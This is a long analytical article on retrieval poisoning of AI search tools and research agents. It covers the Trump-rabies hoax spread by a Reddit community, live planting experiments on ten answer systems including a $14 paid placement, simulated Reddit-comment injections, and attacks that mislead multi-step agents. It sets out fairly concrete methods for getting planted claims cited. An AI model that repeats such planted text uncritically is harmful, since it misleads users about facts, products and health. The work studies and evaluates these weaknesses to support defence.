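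Reporters traced the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit community that posts absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The community began in January and had about 45,000 members by the summer, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The link to Reddit is plausible because a post from the campaign, quoted in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026), and the WKNA49 article both have Robert F. Kennedy Jr. recommending being bitten by Vance as a way to gain superpowers. Two people are unlikely to have thought of that independently. But the overlap does not establish who copied whom, or whether WKNA49 misunderstood the joke or was part of it.

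Later accounts confuse these steps. Tom's Guide says the chatbot got its information from Reddit, and calls WKNA49 an official news channel. But neither of the two pages that Search Assist cited was on Reddit, so if the claim started there, it seems to have reached Search Assist through a site that looked like a news outlet. Gray calls the group r/poison and describes a synchronised attack. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the story to a hallucination influenced by "poisoned training or input data".

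Training is an unlikely cause. The hoax dated Trump's death to 7 June, and the AI Incident Database dates the incident to 25 June, which leaves 18 days for a developer to collect the text, train a model on it and release the result. Search Assist can pick up a false claim much faster. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, it scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from it, and links to one or two sources. Search Engine Journal makes the same argument about Germain's hoax and the false September update Ray found: nobody retrained the models between the time the false page was published and the time the false answer appeared. "Hallucination" is also a poor description, since the model did not make up the claim.

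It is less clear what people typed to get the answer. Gray says it appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. If so, Search Assist relied on one hoax despite an enormous amount of current news about a living president. The failure would be easier to understand if users had asked specifically about Trump and rabies, because that would have steered the search towards the hoax. It is also unknown how many people saw or believed the answer.

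### Did the claims succeed because nothing contradicted them?

According to Ray, Google responded to the hot-dog answers by saying that "data voids" can lead to lower-quality results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. A retriever returns the best matches it can find, however poor, so the only page about journalists' hot-dog records will come first. Ray replies that this does not excuse a product that had been live for two years and served hundreds of millions of people. That complaint about responsibility is fair, but Google's explanation could still be correct.

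ChatGPT's results in *The RAG Paradox* fit it well. The answers cited a planted text for 15 of 20 questions about invented people, but for only two of the 20 about everyday matters and products. Perplexity's results fit less well, because its accuracy on products was as low as on invented people. One reason may be that many of the questions on supposedly familiar subjects were obscure. One was whether Korean supermarkets on a particular street in Manhattan withhold loyalty points from customers who pay by card, which very few people write about.

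Wider coverage of a subject seems to have helped mainly by keeping the planted text out of ChatGPT's cited sources. If every wrong answer came from a planted text that ChatGPT cited, then ChatGPT repeated the false claim in 12 of the 15 cases where it cited a planted text about an invented person, and in all seven such cases for the other three groups combined. These counts show no sign that ChatGPT got better at rejecting a false text when the subject was better known. However, seven cases is very few, and a system may leave a page out of its citations because it read the page and rejected it.

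In several of these cases, other published text did contradict the falsehoods. The invented people already had profiles, also written by the researchers, that gave different details. The rare species had Wikipedia articles, which the team used to write the questions, and Perplexity still got 14 of 20 wrong. Ray's fake update was missing from Google's public list of core updates. ChatGPT's answer mentioned a mismatch of this sort, but AI Overviews apparently did not take it into account. PoisonedRAG reports similar laboratory results, with one false passage among four ordinary ones producing the false answer about half the time.

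A narrower version of the explanation still holds, because a void can belong to a question even when the subject is famous. There are millions of pages about Trump, but before the hoax nobody had a reason to write that he had not died of rabies. The evidence against the claim was indirect, consisting of reports of what the president did after 7 June. A search for "Trump" and "rabies" would favour the hoax over those reports, and a system that did retrieve them would have to infer from, say, a speech that he was still alive. The evidence against Ray's update was also indirect, since Google's list contradicted her only by leaving it out.

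These cases are weak evidence about disputes in which both sides have published a great deal. A model has no training data on a made-up hot-dog contest, and repeating the only available page is close to what people want a search tool to do. But the answer system left out the context. As Germain points out, a reader who sees him at the top of a list on his own website has reason to be suspicious. On a war or a vaccine, by contrast, the model's training data usually includes many accounts, and a search can return news reports and fact-checks along with the false claim.

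The evidence on contested subjects is much more reassuring than the hot-dog test would suggest. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), done with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested false narratives spread by foreign states. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back, and did better than traditional search engines. AI summaries in search results did less well than the chatbots but still pushed back in a majority of cases.

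General accuracy figures don't show how often planted facts turn up in everyday use either. Ray cites an analysis for the *New York Times* that found AI Overviews to be 91% accurate, and combines it with Google's five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Search Engine Journal adds that the analysis used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The hourly estimate depends on every search producing an AI Overview and on people's searches resembling the test questions. Even if both were true, it would include every kind of error, and planted text may cause very few of them.

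A propagandist can also create a void inside a well-covered dispute by inventing a detail. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives an example in which Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had been killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The war has had years of coverage, but there was no such pilot, so only the false reports mentioned the name until somebody checked.

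Users may not have to ask about an invented thing to be told about it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania, as she discusses in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. According to Smithsonian magazine, someone who told ChatGPT about sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids might have received bixonimania as a possible explanation. It is unclear from this whether such answers were common. If they were, switching off AI summaries for obscure searches would not have prevented them, because there is plenty of reliable material on sore eyes.

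## Ordinary posts measured on ten AI search platforms

The hot-dog page and the fake core update got into commercial answers, but a few successes don't show how often such attempts work, or how much depends on where somebody posts. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the broadest live test so far, described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. It covered ten answer systems: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese products (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). In March and April 2026 they mapped which sites these systems cite, tried to open accounts and post on many of those sites, and published articles containing unique markers so they could trace later answers back to the articles.

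### Where the citations go

The map comes from 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and opinions, roughly half in Chinese and half in English. Each system got each question once. The answers contained 17,211 citations of pages on 6,356 domains. Grok produced more than a third of the citations because it lists about 52 pages per question, while the others list 7 to 15. The figures for single systems are therefore more useful than the totals.

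Liu and colleagues measure concentration by the share of a system's citations that go to its 20 most-cited domains. That share ranges from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin. Wenxin's most-cited source, the self-publishing site Baijiahao, received 20.0% of its citations, while ChatGPT's most-cited source, Wikipedia, received 3.2%. Citations were least concentrated for news, with a median top-20 share of 30.7%, compared with 41.5% to 46.8% for the other three subjects.

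Studies of news citations have found similar results. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models and found that most of the news citations went to a small number of outlets. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers 77 countries and seven AI systems. It reports that in 67% to 86% of countries, the systems cite a narrower set of outlets than audiences visit.

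However, the most-cited sites differ a lot between systems. On average, two systems share six or seven of their top 20 domains (a mean Jaccard overlap, the number of shared domains divided by the number of domains on either list, of 0.201). Ownership explains part of this difference. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by its parent company, Baidu, which is 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other systems. Doubao similarly gave 25.9% of its citations to sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance.

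When an AI search system takes most of its citations from a few sites, the risk depends on who can post on those sites. A system that relied mainly on 20 carefully edited reference works, for example, would be hard for a stranger to influence.

### Who can post there

For each system, six to ten of the ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish something. The researchers picked 22 publishing sites connected to heavily or widely cited domains, tried to register three accounts on each, and published up to 20 harmless test posts per account. Opening an account was easy or moderately easy on 19 of the sites, and posts went up within minutes or without visible review on 18. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both account setup and posting.

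The others required credentials such as certification, an existing following or partner status. Anyone with an email address can open a Reddit account, but newcomers face reputation requirements, and the communities delete posts strictly.

The figure of 15 out of 22 is weak evidence about cited sites in general, because the team chose sites that were often cited and seemed open. The sample leaves out Wikipedia, ChatGPT's top source. The test posts were also benign, and moderators might treat a false or promotional post differently. An open site can still carry plenty of professional material, so a citation of YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's channel.

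A larger study of Chinese-language systems helps with this last point. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, put 614 questions to the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen, three times each, and analysed 160,860 citations. They work for a Beijing company whose AI-search monitoring tool collected the data, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in any particular result. They could sort 99% of the citations by type of site:

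| Type of site | Share of citations | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News media | 28.8% | 676 |
| Industry portals | 24.1% | 810 |
| Social media and independent creators | 16.4% | 68 |
| Company websites | 12.9% | 6,589 |
| Online shops | 7.6% | 285 |
| Encyclopedias | 5.7% | 54 |
| Government | 4.5% | 1,225 |

Only about a sixth of the citations went to sites where anyone can clearly publish. The share of user-written pages could be higher, because some Chinese news portals also host articles by ordinary account holders, and classifying pages by domain can't separate these from the portals' news. Government sites received a larger share of citations on two high-stakes subjects, law (14.7%) and health care (8.2%), but most citations on those subjects still went elsewhere.

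Zhen and colleagues also find that a system's web and app versions can behave very differently. Qwen's two versions cited no pages in common for 64.2% of questions. Liu and colleagues collected the data for their map through a browser, so it may not describe what people see on their phones.

### One concept, one keyboard and one opinion

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote about three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published one article per topic on each of nine sites that the systems already cited, for a total of 27 articles. They then asked all ten systems five questions per topic every day for a week and collected 1,004 responses.

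They report a citation rate (the share of responses that link to one of their articles) and a marker rate (the share whose text contains one of the planted details). The two middle columns below count only responses from the day a system first cited an article on that topic.

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation | Citation rate, all systems, whole week (approximate) |
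| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

Starting the count at the first citation removes differences in how quickly the systems pick up new pages. It also leaves out every system that never cited the article and guarantees at least one success for each system that remains. Yuanbao's 100% rate for the concept comes from five responses on a single day. So 62.9% is an estimate of how often a system cites the articles once it has started to, not of the chance that a new post gets cited.

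Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of responses cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the 1,004 responses were spread evenly over the topics, which must be roughly true.

The concept and the keyboard were both made up and new to the web, so the gap between them probably comes from what the questions asked. When someone asks for a definition of an unknown term, the system has little else to cite, but it can show many real keyboards to someone who wants to buy one. The programmer question had the most competition from existing pages and produced the weakest effect, with three responses with a marker in the week after first citation. This pattern fits the data-void explanation of the hot-dog case.

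Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern similarly but do not claim to have isolated a cause, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all change together. Their effects cannot be separated with only one topic of each type. They calculated the confidence interval for the concept's citation rate (56% to 69%) as if the 205 responses were independent, although all concern the same concept and the same nine articles.

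### What a marker can and cannot prove

Before publishing, the team checked that the systems didn't already know the planted details. For the invented topics they calculated

prior knowledge = systems that gave a substantive answer before publication ÷ 10

and required a value below 0.05. With ten systems the value moves in steps of 0.1, so in practice no system could have known anything. For the opinion topic, where every system had plenty to say, they applied the same test to the markers instead. They also searched the ordinary web for them.

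If a marker then appears in an answer, it almost certainly came from the planted articles or copies of them. The evidence for the marker's source is about as strong as a live experiment can provide, and clearly stronger than in the case of Ray's fake core update.

But a marker doesn't show which of the nine articles influenced the answer, or whether the choice of site mattered. It also doesn't show that the system presented the claim as true, because an answer that repeats a planted statistic and calls it unverified counts the same as one that states it as fact. On the programmer question, a marker shows that planted material entered the answer, but the conclusion might have been the same without it.

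The weaker markers on the list include the name of the invented concept, which a system could copy from the question, and the ordinary phrase "junior developers". Two researchers reviewed the matches and were supposed to count only those they could attribute to the articles. They seem to have applied this rule strictly, because Perplexity has a marker rate of zero over 35 responses about the concept, and it could hardly have explained the concept 35 times without naming it.

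A missing marker is weaker evidence than a present one, because a system can use an article's argument and drop the figures. Perplexity cited the concept articles in 13 of those 35 responses. Google AI cited them in 15 of 33 but repeated a marker in only two, while Doubao cited them in 30 of 35 and repeated a marker in 23. Perplexity was the easier system to mislead in the test by Choi and colleagues, but each question in that test asked for the exact fact that the researchers had falsified. When a question is general, a system can more easily cite a page without using its distinctive claims.

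### Ten more inventions, and DeepSeek

One concept is weak evidence, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more made-up concepts, including a TV show, a snack shop, a toy and a theme park. They used three articles for each. Over a week, each of ten systems answered three questions a day about every concept, for 2,100 responses.

Nine of the ten inventions produced at least one citation. The number of systems that cited an article ranged from zero to eight per invention, and in total systems cited an article in 49 of the 100 combinations of system and invention. Across all responses, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker. These rates include the systems that never responded to the articles, so they should be compared with the concept's 39% over the whole week, not its 62.9%.

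The one failure involved a scented storage box. On inspection, the systems appeared to have searched for the wrong thing because they misread or rewrote the product's name, a step that an outsider can't control.

The replication greatly strengthens the evidence for the result on invented things. It provides no evidence about the harder cases, because all ten topics were fictitious and harmless, and the team used the three publishing sites that had worked best the first time. Nobody has yet repeated the opinion test, which matters most for politics or medicine.

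DeepSeek cited none of the articles in either the main experiment or the replication. Its citations are the most widely spread of the ten systems, so a few articles on a few popular sites may have had less chance of being picked, and the result doesn't establish that DeepSeek has a better filter. Zhen and colleagues likewise find that DeepSeek draws on the broadest range of sources of their four systems, with its top domain at only about 5% of citations. However, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GEOHunter* that all nine assistants they tested, including DeepSeek, cited articles from a large paid-posting network.

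### One article against twenty

Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of site affects whether AI systems use an article in their answers. They wrote pairs of matched articles about five obscure travel destinations, then published one article of each pair on a site that the systems cite often and the other on a site that the systems rarely or never cite. The two articles gave conflicting details so that the researchers could tell which one an answer had used.

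The article on the often-cited site showed up first in all five pairs. If the site made no difference, that would happen about one time in 32. The researchers then kept adding articles on the rarely cited sites. In the best case, a site first showed up after 20 articles ("over 20" in the paper's abstract). The worst case was a self-hosted WordPress blog, where 40 articles got no citation within a week.

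The paper warns against treating one post on a popular site as worth 20 elsewhere. Some of the apparent effect of the later articles may come from the extra time the systems had to find the site. Personal websites can also work, as Germain's hot-dog ranking shows, but his site already existed and no other page answered the question. The travel destinations were real places that already had at least some coverage.

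Posting more articles on the same popular site had a modest effect. The team published between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented products, and total citations rose from 24 for the product with one article to 128 for the product with 20. Each product got only 50 responses (five questions to each of ten systems), so many answers about the product with 20 articles must have cited several of them at once. Part of the increase therefore came from more citations per answer rather than from more answers citing the articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles at any volume. Each volume used a different product, so differences between the products may also account for some of the rise.

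### A $14 purchase

The researchers also paid someone else to post for them. Posing as scientists who wanted more visibility for a recent publication, they asked a seller in the growing market for such placement to promote an imaging technique that doesn't exist. The cheapest option cost $14. The payment went through at 18:16, and by 18:44 the seller had delivered 13 public posts on five sites. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers, which no system had produced before the purchase.

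This test covered one seller, one topic and one answer system, and the topic was again a complete void. The same posts might have worked as well if the researchers had written them for free. The money bought speed and accounts with a history. The seller's accounts had posted about unrelated commercial subjects, which could help a site spot them.

### False articles on real websites

Experiments like this put false statements in front of people who haven't agreed to take part. A simulation would avoid that, but it couldn't show whether a live system finds a new post.

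As precautions, Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, avoided real people and organisations, and deleted the articles under their control within four weeks of each phase. They reported their findings to all ten companies, and six acknowledged them. The paper refers to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, but does not mention approval by an ethics board.

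Two of these precautions look weaker in practice. According to the paper, the travel articles avoided safety and medical claims, but its summary of the planted details includes toxic gas, sea water unsuitable for swimming, and camping close to a lava lake. The places are real, and a traveller could have acted on the answers.

Deletion also took effect slowly. The researchers removed the 27 articles from the main experiment after day 11 and kept asking questions until day 15. Citations fell, and those on the opinion topic had stopped by day 12, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on day 15. The 13 purchased posts were harder to remove because the researchers didn't own the accounts and could only ask the seller and the sites to take them down.

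### Cited, used and believed

Many cited pages contribute little or nothing to the answer. Zhen and colleagues found that answers from DeepSeek and Yuanbao, the two systems that mark where each source supports the text, list an average of 10.5 sources, about 3.5 of which never appear in the body. Across all four systems, they classed 55.1% of citations as nominal, meaning the answer made little identifiable use of the page. A language model did this grading, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

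In the data behind *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, encyclopedia pages had about three times as much influence on the wording of answers as news pages did.

The same narrowing happens to brands. Only 8.3% of the brands mentioned in an answer's cited pages also appear in the answer. The cited pages behind an average answer mention about 140 brands, so a readable answer has to leave most of them out. A brand found in just one cited page reaches the answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a brand found in 11 or more. Repetition may cause some of this difference, but brands that suit the question may also be mentioned more often everywhere.

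It can go the other way as well: about 13% of the brand mentions in answers matched none of the cited pages.

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether readers believe the answers. Other experiments suggest that people respond more to the presence of citations than to their quality. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) replaced one reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link and, over 5,495 ratings, found no significant change in trust or in willingness to share the answer. Yang also found that the quality of the cited news sources did not significantly influence user satisfaction.

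Ding and colleagues did find lower trust among people who checked the citations. But participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted the answers may have been more likely to do so. Checking is better at exposing a random or broken link than a planted one, because a reader who follows a link to one of Liu and colleagues' articles finds a working page, on a well-known site, that supports the answer.

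## Reddit comments and deep-research agents

Liu and colleagues tested ordinary answers. A deep-research agent runs many searches, using early results to guide later ones, and then writes a long report. OpenAI and Google both offer such agents under the name Deep Research.

An outsider can't predict a deep-research agent's searches, because the agent makes them up as it goes and they change from run to run. But Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that many of the searches lead to the same few pages, and that ordinary users write a good share of those pages. Even without predicting the searches, an outsider may therefore be able to plant text where the agent will read it. Reading more sources might still help the agent resist a false comment, because the comment faces more competition and the agent has more chances to notice that nothing else supports it.

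### Many searches, the same pages

The Cornell team asked three open research systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling an internet contract, antivirus software, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and brunch in Detroit. STORM researches a subject from several perspectives, Co-STORM runs a discussion between agents, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics. All three got Google results through the same commercial service.

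User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. This would not help an attacker much if every question led to a different thread. So Zhang and colleagues also measured recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which a system retrieves a given page:

recurrence of page u = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[u ∈ R(qᵢ)]

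Here n is the number of questions on the topic, R(qᵢ) is the set of pages that the system retrieves for question i, and 1[…] counts the questions for which u is among them. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison, which gives the video a recurrence of 1. STORM retrieved 163 user-written pages for at least two questions on the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. Each system retrieved at least one such page for 10 or more of the 11 topics.

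These numbers are less surprising than they look because the 176 questions come from only 16 starting questions, each with ten rewordings by GPT-5.1. All 11 product-comparison questions, for example, ask about the same two vacuum cleaners, so a good search engine should return similar pages for them. Still, some pages came up for more than one starting question. One page appeared for 16 of STORM's questions, and each starting question has only 11 versions.

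The team also picked topics where people value advice from other users and someone could profit from manipulating it, so the figures don't describe web searches in general. For weight-loss supplements, almost no user-written pages recurred, probably because health authorities and similar sites filled the results. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so altering one of them could affect both systems, though systems with different search providers might overlap less.

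### A sentence added on the way

To test an attack without posting anything, Zhang and colleagues placed software between the search service and the three systems. The software added a short promotion for an invented restaurant, app or service to the text the system received, but only when a chosen page appeared in the real results. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers, confirms that they never posted on the live Reddit site.

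In the main test, the systems received each page as a snippet of about 25 words. The promotion added about 13 more, so it made up roughly a third of the text they received from that page.

This is more realistic than PoisonedRAG's design, because here Google's ranking determined whether the altered page appeared. But the simulation favored the attacker in two ways. The team chose each page from logs of what the same system had retrieved for the same questions, and an outsider can't see those logs. Whenever the page appeared, its snippet also included the promotion, which a real snippet would often leave out.

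Zhang and colleagues place the comment at the end of the text, which they describe as the least favourable position for the attacker. That is fair for a whole thread, but position hardly matters in a snippet of under 40 words. They acknowledge that the simulation also leaves out moderators, who might delete the comment, and the delay before a search engine indexes it.

### What the headline figure measures

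The altered page came back in 60.6% of Co-STORM's runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs named the invented entity. So:

chance of a mention = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

That is about 30.7% of all reports. The same calculation works for the other two systems, again with one altered page per topic:

| System | Exposure | Mention once exposed | Mention in all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
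| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents cite the planted text in 38–51% of their reports. Those figures actually measure how often reports mentioned the invention when the altered page had appeared. Across all reports, 22–37% mentioned the invention, while citations of the page were more common, at 34–61%. Co-STORM cited the page every time it appeared but named the invention only about half the time.

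Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 33–46%. Altering every result from one online community raised STORM's rate to 51%, but OmniThink's was 20%, slightly lower than with a single page. OmniThink received planted text in 86% of those runs, and it named the invention in 23% of the runs where it received that text. It keeps only the passages that best match each part of its report, which seems to remove some of the planted text.

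### Roadside assistance and cryptocurrency

Once a page had appeared, the chance of a mention depended heavily on the subject. Across the three systems, it ranged from 45% to 100% for alternatives to the AAA, an American roadside-assistance club, and from 0% to 30% for cryptocurrency investments. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an unknown towing company fits easily into a list of towing companies, while models are more cautious about an unknown coin.

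The vacuum-cleaner comparison also had low rates, 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM, probably because a question about which of two named products is better leaves little room for a third. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on the live web, where answers repeated details of an invented concept much more often than details of an invented keyboard.

Most topics have only 11 questions, and not all of them led to exposure, so some of these rates are based on ten reports or fewer. The gap between roadside assistance and cryptocurrency is probably real, but the ranking of the topics in between could easily change in a second run.

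### Whole threads instead of snippets

The three systems normally receive only Reddit snippets because Reddit blocks their simple requests for full pages. Commercial products may have better access, so the researchers ran a second test with complete threads from a Reddit archive, which had a median length of about 1,000 words. They altered three pages per topic and lengthened the promotion to about 130 words, which still made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything a system retrieved.

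| System | Snippets: mention once exposed | Snippets: mention in all reports | Whole threads: mention once exposed | Whole threads: mention in all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 40.9% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 45.8% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 32.8% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Both halves of the table refer to three altered pages. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the whole threads with the snippet test that altered one page, and find that Co-STORM's rate once exposed hardly changed. In the table's fairer comparison, the rate once exposed drops by 9 to 12 points for all three systems, and the share of all reports falls by roughly 15 to 22 points. A long thread therefore does dilute a planted comment, even one that is ten times longer, but only modestly given how little of the material the comment makes up.

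The abstract attributes this test's 30–53% figures to an attack on an entire subreddit, but the results section gives them for three pages. These figures, too, count only the runs in which an altered page appeared.

### A supplement that does not exist

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit reported that marketers were already trying this. In response, Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 new questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take a substance, mostly peptides and other compounds with little evidence behind them. They ran these only through Co-STORM, with snippets, and promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

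Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports, which is 46.5% of the exposed reports and 10% of the total. The rate among exposed reports is close to the 50.6% from the main test, so nearly all of the difference in the overall rate comes from exposure. These questions were much more varied than those in the main test and led to an altered page only about a third as often. This suggests that the high exposure in the main test depended heavily on its reworded questions.

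The researchers counted appearances of the compound's name, though the paper describes the 10% as recommendations. The example in the paper says only that some users had switched to the compound. Even such a mention could do harm, because a reader might look for the compound, and a dishonest seller could sell anything under an invented name.

### An old model, and two products that nobody attacked

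GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024 and that is now several generations old, wrote all of these reports. The choice of model matters less for exposure than for how often the model repeats what it receives. Exposure depends largely on Google's results, so a newer model might receive planted text about as often, although it would also write different searches. The Cornell experiment can't show whether a newer model would repeat that text half the time.

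With OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues only counted what the agents cited for the same 176 questions. They did not attack either company's products, although 404 Media's article opens by saying that a 13-word snippet is often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. An attack would have required placing their software inside the companies' servers, which they could not do, or publishing false promotions on the live web, which they considered unethical.

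Gemini Deep Research gave 5,157 citations, of which 623 (12.1%) pointed to user-generated content. It cited 102 of these pages for more than one question on a topic, including a YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract that it cited for 19 questions. OpenAI Deep Research gave 748 citations, of which three (0.4%) pointed to user-generated content. The OpenAI agent ran on o4-mini, and the Gemini agent was a preview version from December 2025, so the current products may behave differently.

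Gemini therefore relied on recurring user-written pages, as the attack requires, but its citations don't show how often it would repeat a planted comment. OpenAI's 0.4% is reassuring only if its agent avoids such pages. The agent may instead read them and cite something else.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting manipulated content and fake accounts for 20 years, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. The simulation couldn't test these defenses. Tingwei Zhang, a co-author, doubts that moderators can do much about such short comments, because a fake restaurant tip looks the same as a real one. The team's tests of automatic filters were also discouraging.

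### Agents that reason between searches

Some agents reason after every search, comparing what they found with the original question, discarding what doesn't fit and deciding whether to search again. This should make them harder to mislead. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *The RAG Paradox*, tested this on two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, each with two open models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three datasets whose questions require combining several facts. An attack succeeded if the final output contained a fixed harmful phrase unrelated to the question.

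Seven older black-box attacks mostly failed. Against WebThinker, none succeeded on more than 18% of questions, and PoisonedRAG succeeded on at most 10% with both designs. In the paper's examples, the agent identifies a document as irrelevant or as contradicting other evidence, returns to the question and searches again.

The new attack uses coordinated documents that gradually draw the agent away from the question over several searches. It succeeded on 23–78% of questions, depending on the agent and the dataset. Merging the same content into a single document lowered the rate to 5–41%, so the sequence clearly mattered. *FORGE* (2026) identifies the same weakness in deep-research agents. An agent's early findings change its research plan, and the plan determines what it finds next, so one planted document can influence later searches.

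The new attack outperforms older ones less consistently than the range suggests. With ReAct and the Qwen model, one older attack reached 35%, 61% and 53% on the three datasets, while the new one reached 39%, 66% and 54%. Overall, the improvement over the best older attack was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons.

These tests also gave the attacker a lot of help. The documents went directly into fixed collections, where they didn't have to compete with the rest of the web, and the attacker could see the agent's searches, which some commercial products display. When Choi and colleagues hid the searches, the attack succeeded against WebThinker 23–38% of the time. The attack also relies partly on instructions to the model, so it resembles indirect prompt injection as much as it does a misleading Reddit comment.

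The older attacks did damage that their success rates don't measure. On one dataset, PoisonedRAG produced the harmful phrase for at most 2% of questions, but the share of responses containing the correct answer fell by 13 to 23 percentage points. An unrelated phrase is also hard to get into an answer, and an agent that rejects one may still accept a false answer that sounds right.

### One plausible document

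Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents misleading documents that supported plausible but false conclusions on 100 research tasks. They tested two open agent designs, with three models each, and Gemini Deep Research. On average, 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when the agent was given one such document, and none did without one. Gemini's results were broadly similar to those of the open systems.

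Planting more documents did little to increase success, and neither did ranking them higher in the search results. In PoisonedRAG's results, by contrast, success rose steadily with the number of planted passages. Perhaps an agent that writes a long report needs only one source for each point. The source's apparent authority and the document's style did matter, which seems to conflict with Zhang's remark to 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. By default, the planted documents looked like research papers from prominent institutions, so the 54.7% probably overstates what a forum comment could achieve.

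Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access check every document, and kept only those that all five identified as misleading. The five included the three models that later ran the open agents. A model could therefore recognise a document as misleading when checking it was the whole task, and still adopt its conclusion while writing a report.

True evidence elsewhere in the collection doesn't necessarily prevent this. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026) has a correct answer that an agent can work out from either of two sets of records, such as delivery logs and certificates. The researchers left these records in place and added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% accuracy to 26.0%, GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. The design favours the false document,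 because the agent has to piece together the right answer from several places but can read the wrong one in a single document. For many real questions, there is also a page that states the right answer directly.

More searching would help only if a conflict between sources prompted the agent to do it. Shah and Ozgur (2026) found little such effect in *Synthetic Web*. They built four small artificial webs, with 15,476 articles in total about invented people and events, and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while its average number of searches and page visits rose only from 6.45 to 6.61, although it was allowed up to 100 rounds of them. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the task was solvable.

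These three experiments made exposure certain or very likely, so they mostly measure adoption. They also don't compare an agent with a simpler system, and an agent that is easy to mislead could still be an improvement on one.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, compared repeated searching with a single search in two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. They mixed pages promoting invented brands of sunscreen, power banks and other products into a collection of 72,039 real web pages. Both models endorsed the invented brands less often when they could search repeatedly. The difference remained when the researchers counted only questions for which the planted pages had reached the model in both setups. Repeated searching did not make the models reliably better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Letting them reason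 explicitly before answering did, and it also reduced endorsements from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen.

Repeated searching and reasoning make an agent less likely to repeat a planted claim, but the protection is far from complete, largely because agents seldom use the extra searches to check a claim. Across the ten models that Bi and colleagues tested with ordinary instructions, agents looked for and found independent evidence about an invented brand in only about 2% of the runs in which they saw one.

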